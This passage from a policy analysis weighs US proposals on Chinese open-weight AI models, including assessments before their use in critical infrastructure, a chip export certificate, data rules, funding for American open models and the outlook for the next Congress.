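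Chinese open models would need an outside assessment and a time-limited permission before being used in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. A power company would need both to schedule repairs with Qwen, but an online shop could use the same model to write product descriptions without either. This is more selective than a ban because a well-made model can pass. An assessment can distinguish GLM-5.2 from DeepSeek's less secure 2025 models, which a rule based on nationality would treat the same way.

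The time limit makes sense even though a downloaded model doesn't change, because attackers keep inventing new methods. A model that was safe in 2026 may be easy to hijack in 2028. Derivatives are harder to deal with. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so an assessment of the original Qwen is weak evidence about the safety of a version that a hospital has trained on its own records. But if every version needs its own assessment, a company like DoorDash, which uses 25 Chinese model families, could need dozens.

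The commission proposed a chip export rule that *Two Loops* had not suggested. It would change the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China must certify that the sale doesn't crowd out American needs. The test would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them. Its effect would depend almost entirely on how the law defined crowding out. Licensed sales to China have been a tiny part of Nvidia's business, so Nvidia could argue that they hardly affect American buyers. But if factories are already making as much memory as they can, every chip sold to China uses memory that an American customer could have had. Under a strict definition, no exporter could sign the certificate, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

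The data proposals come closest to Luong's second loop, but they don't deal with factories either. The proposed initiative would coordinate federal data management and the recognition of data as an asset. If that means recording data on balance sheets, as in China, Congress might consider that companies close to the state used the Chinese rules most. The commission would also require data brokers to get people's consent before selling their information, and ban the transfer of sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent. Luong had complained that China keeps its data at home while its developers learn from everyone else. The commission's proposals would also keep more American data at home, which would protect people's privacy but wouldn't give American manufacturers more factory data, such as pictures of faulty parts.

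In a bulletin of 10 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called China's draft rules on exporting frontier models a "new tool" in the technology competition. If Beijing used the rules to withhold models, American companies would have a practical reason to find other suppliers, whatever Congress decided.

### Building American alternatives

Almost everyone in the debate says they want better American open models, but they disagree about who should pay for them and whether they would be safe. The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal "safe harbor" that would protect developers of open models from liability if they meet certain conditions. Without this protection, if a court could hold a company responsible for what strangers did with its published weights, the company's lawyers would tell it to keep the model closed. If the conditions are too loose, however, the safe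 harbor would also protect developers who never tested their models.

Legal protection doesn't pay for training. The $5 billion that Congress set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for nearly 180 training runs at the $28 million estimated for Kimi K3. Even if salaries and experiments made each model 20 times as expensive, the money would cover about nine models. But the government would have to keep paying, because users want a new model every few months.

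Critics object that powerful open models also help criminals and Chinese competitors. DeepSeek, for example, built on Meta's Llama. Supporters can reply that attackers already have GLM-5.3, so an American model that is no better at hacking adds little to the danger. But an American model would have to be very good to win customers from the best Chinese ones, and this reply gets weaker as the model improves. The conflict between competing and limiting misuse is much less serious for small models, which are less useful to attackers. Small models are also what factories need, and Qwen's lead is largest there. A programme to publish good small models every few months would be cheaper and safer than trying to beat Kimi, and it fits Luong's argument better.

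### Limits on Chinese models

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) makes the broadest case for treating Chinese models as a threat. It argues that Beijing could use AI systems directly, and that widespread adoption gives it leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It also recommends that officials judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how many months they trail American ones. That is sensible advice about attackers, since any model that can find a flaw in a bank's old software puts the bank in danger. But limits on American users don't protect the bank, because the attacker can still download the model.

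Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) combines testing and standards with restrictions. Defenders of a simple rule against Chinese models have one good argument against relying on tests, which is that no test can rule out a backdoor. For a system that controls part of the electricity grid, it may be reasonable to refuse any model whose developer answers to a rival government, however well the model performs, but the argument is much weaker for a chatbot that helps guests find their keys.

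A ban on downloading would also be nearly impossible to enforce. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes its weights, neither it nor anyone else can control them. The House committees and the commission avoid this problem by targeting federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government can inspect and whose contracts it can cancel.

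The committees also want to penalise companies that copy American models. Their case assumes that copying explains much of China's progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* disputes this, arguing that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. It cites methods in Chinese technical reports that American researchers recognise as original, and the large number of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences. If Brookings is right, penalties might slow Chinese laboratories somewhat but would not stop them from publishing strong models.

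### More pressure on chips

Supporters of tighter chip controls, including Moolenaar, differ from Luong on what decides the competition. Luong expects small models in everyday use, which need few advanced chips, to become more important. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, puts recursive self-improvement at the centre of the argument over controls. This is the idea that AI systems will increasingly design and train their own successors. If they do, a laboratory with five times as many chips could run far more AI researchers and experiments at once, and its lead might grow quickly. That would make chips more important than Luong assumes and reduce the value of an advantage in everyday uses such as inspecting car parts.

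Both views could be true for a while, with American laboratories pulling ahead at the frontier as Chinese models spread through offices and factories. But they lead to different priorities because the government has limited attention and political capital.

Rhodium Group thinks a middle path is more likely than either bargaining with China over technology or strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing. Events at Nvidia show why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress at the start of December that the company had broken no trade laws, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated him after hearing from senior officials, and Trump said he "felt very strongly that he should come back". The Commerce Department had tightened the controls while Huang was away. ChinaTechNews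 argues that closing the most visible leak will not fix a deeper problem with American competitiveness, and Luong makes a similar complaint.

### Letting users choose

Huang is also the most prominent defender of leaving the choice of model to users. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he told Axios, as quoted by Just Security. An industry letter of 27 July supporting open-weight models did not mention China. Huang has an obvious interest, since Chinese open models create demand for Nvidia's chips wherever people run them. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, since American companies have had their own reasons for choosing Chinese models.

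Even if thousands of companies each choose sensibly, the country may end up depending on a few Chinese developers. Defenders of free choice can answer that switching is fairly easy, as DoorDash's account suggests. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, raises another concern, suggesting that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Free choice would not prevent that, though American companies can arguably learn from it what their customers want.

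Disclosure fits with nearly all of these positions. Luong suggested transparency rules, the House committees want a bill of materials, and the commission wants companies to disclose where models come from. People who want customers to choose freely should support disclosure too, because customers can't weigh the risks of a Chinese model without knowing that a product uses one.

### What the next Congress may do

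A new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so supporters of the September bill may have to reintroduce it. The select committee on China will also end unless the new House renews it. The commission will continue, and "Part One" in the title of its AI chapter suggests that it plans to publish more on the subject, perhaps including the factories that its November recommendations seem to have left out.

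Rules on disclosure and federal purchasing probably have the best chance of adoption, since they cost little and don't affect most private users. Congress would have to weigh funding for American open models against everything else in the budget. Nvidia, whose chief executive has the president's support, would oppose a strict certificate for chip exports. The administration can tighten or loosen the chip controls without a vote in Congress, as it did several times in 2025 and 2026.

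During the House's seven-month investigation, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, and each model changed estimates of how far China was behind. Any rules Congress writes will have to cover models that don't exist yet, because a law that named particular models would be out of date before it took effect.
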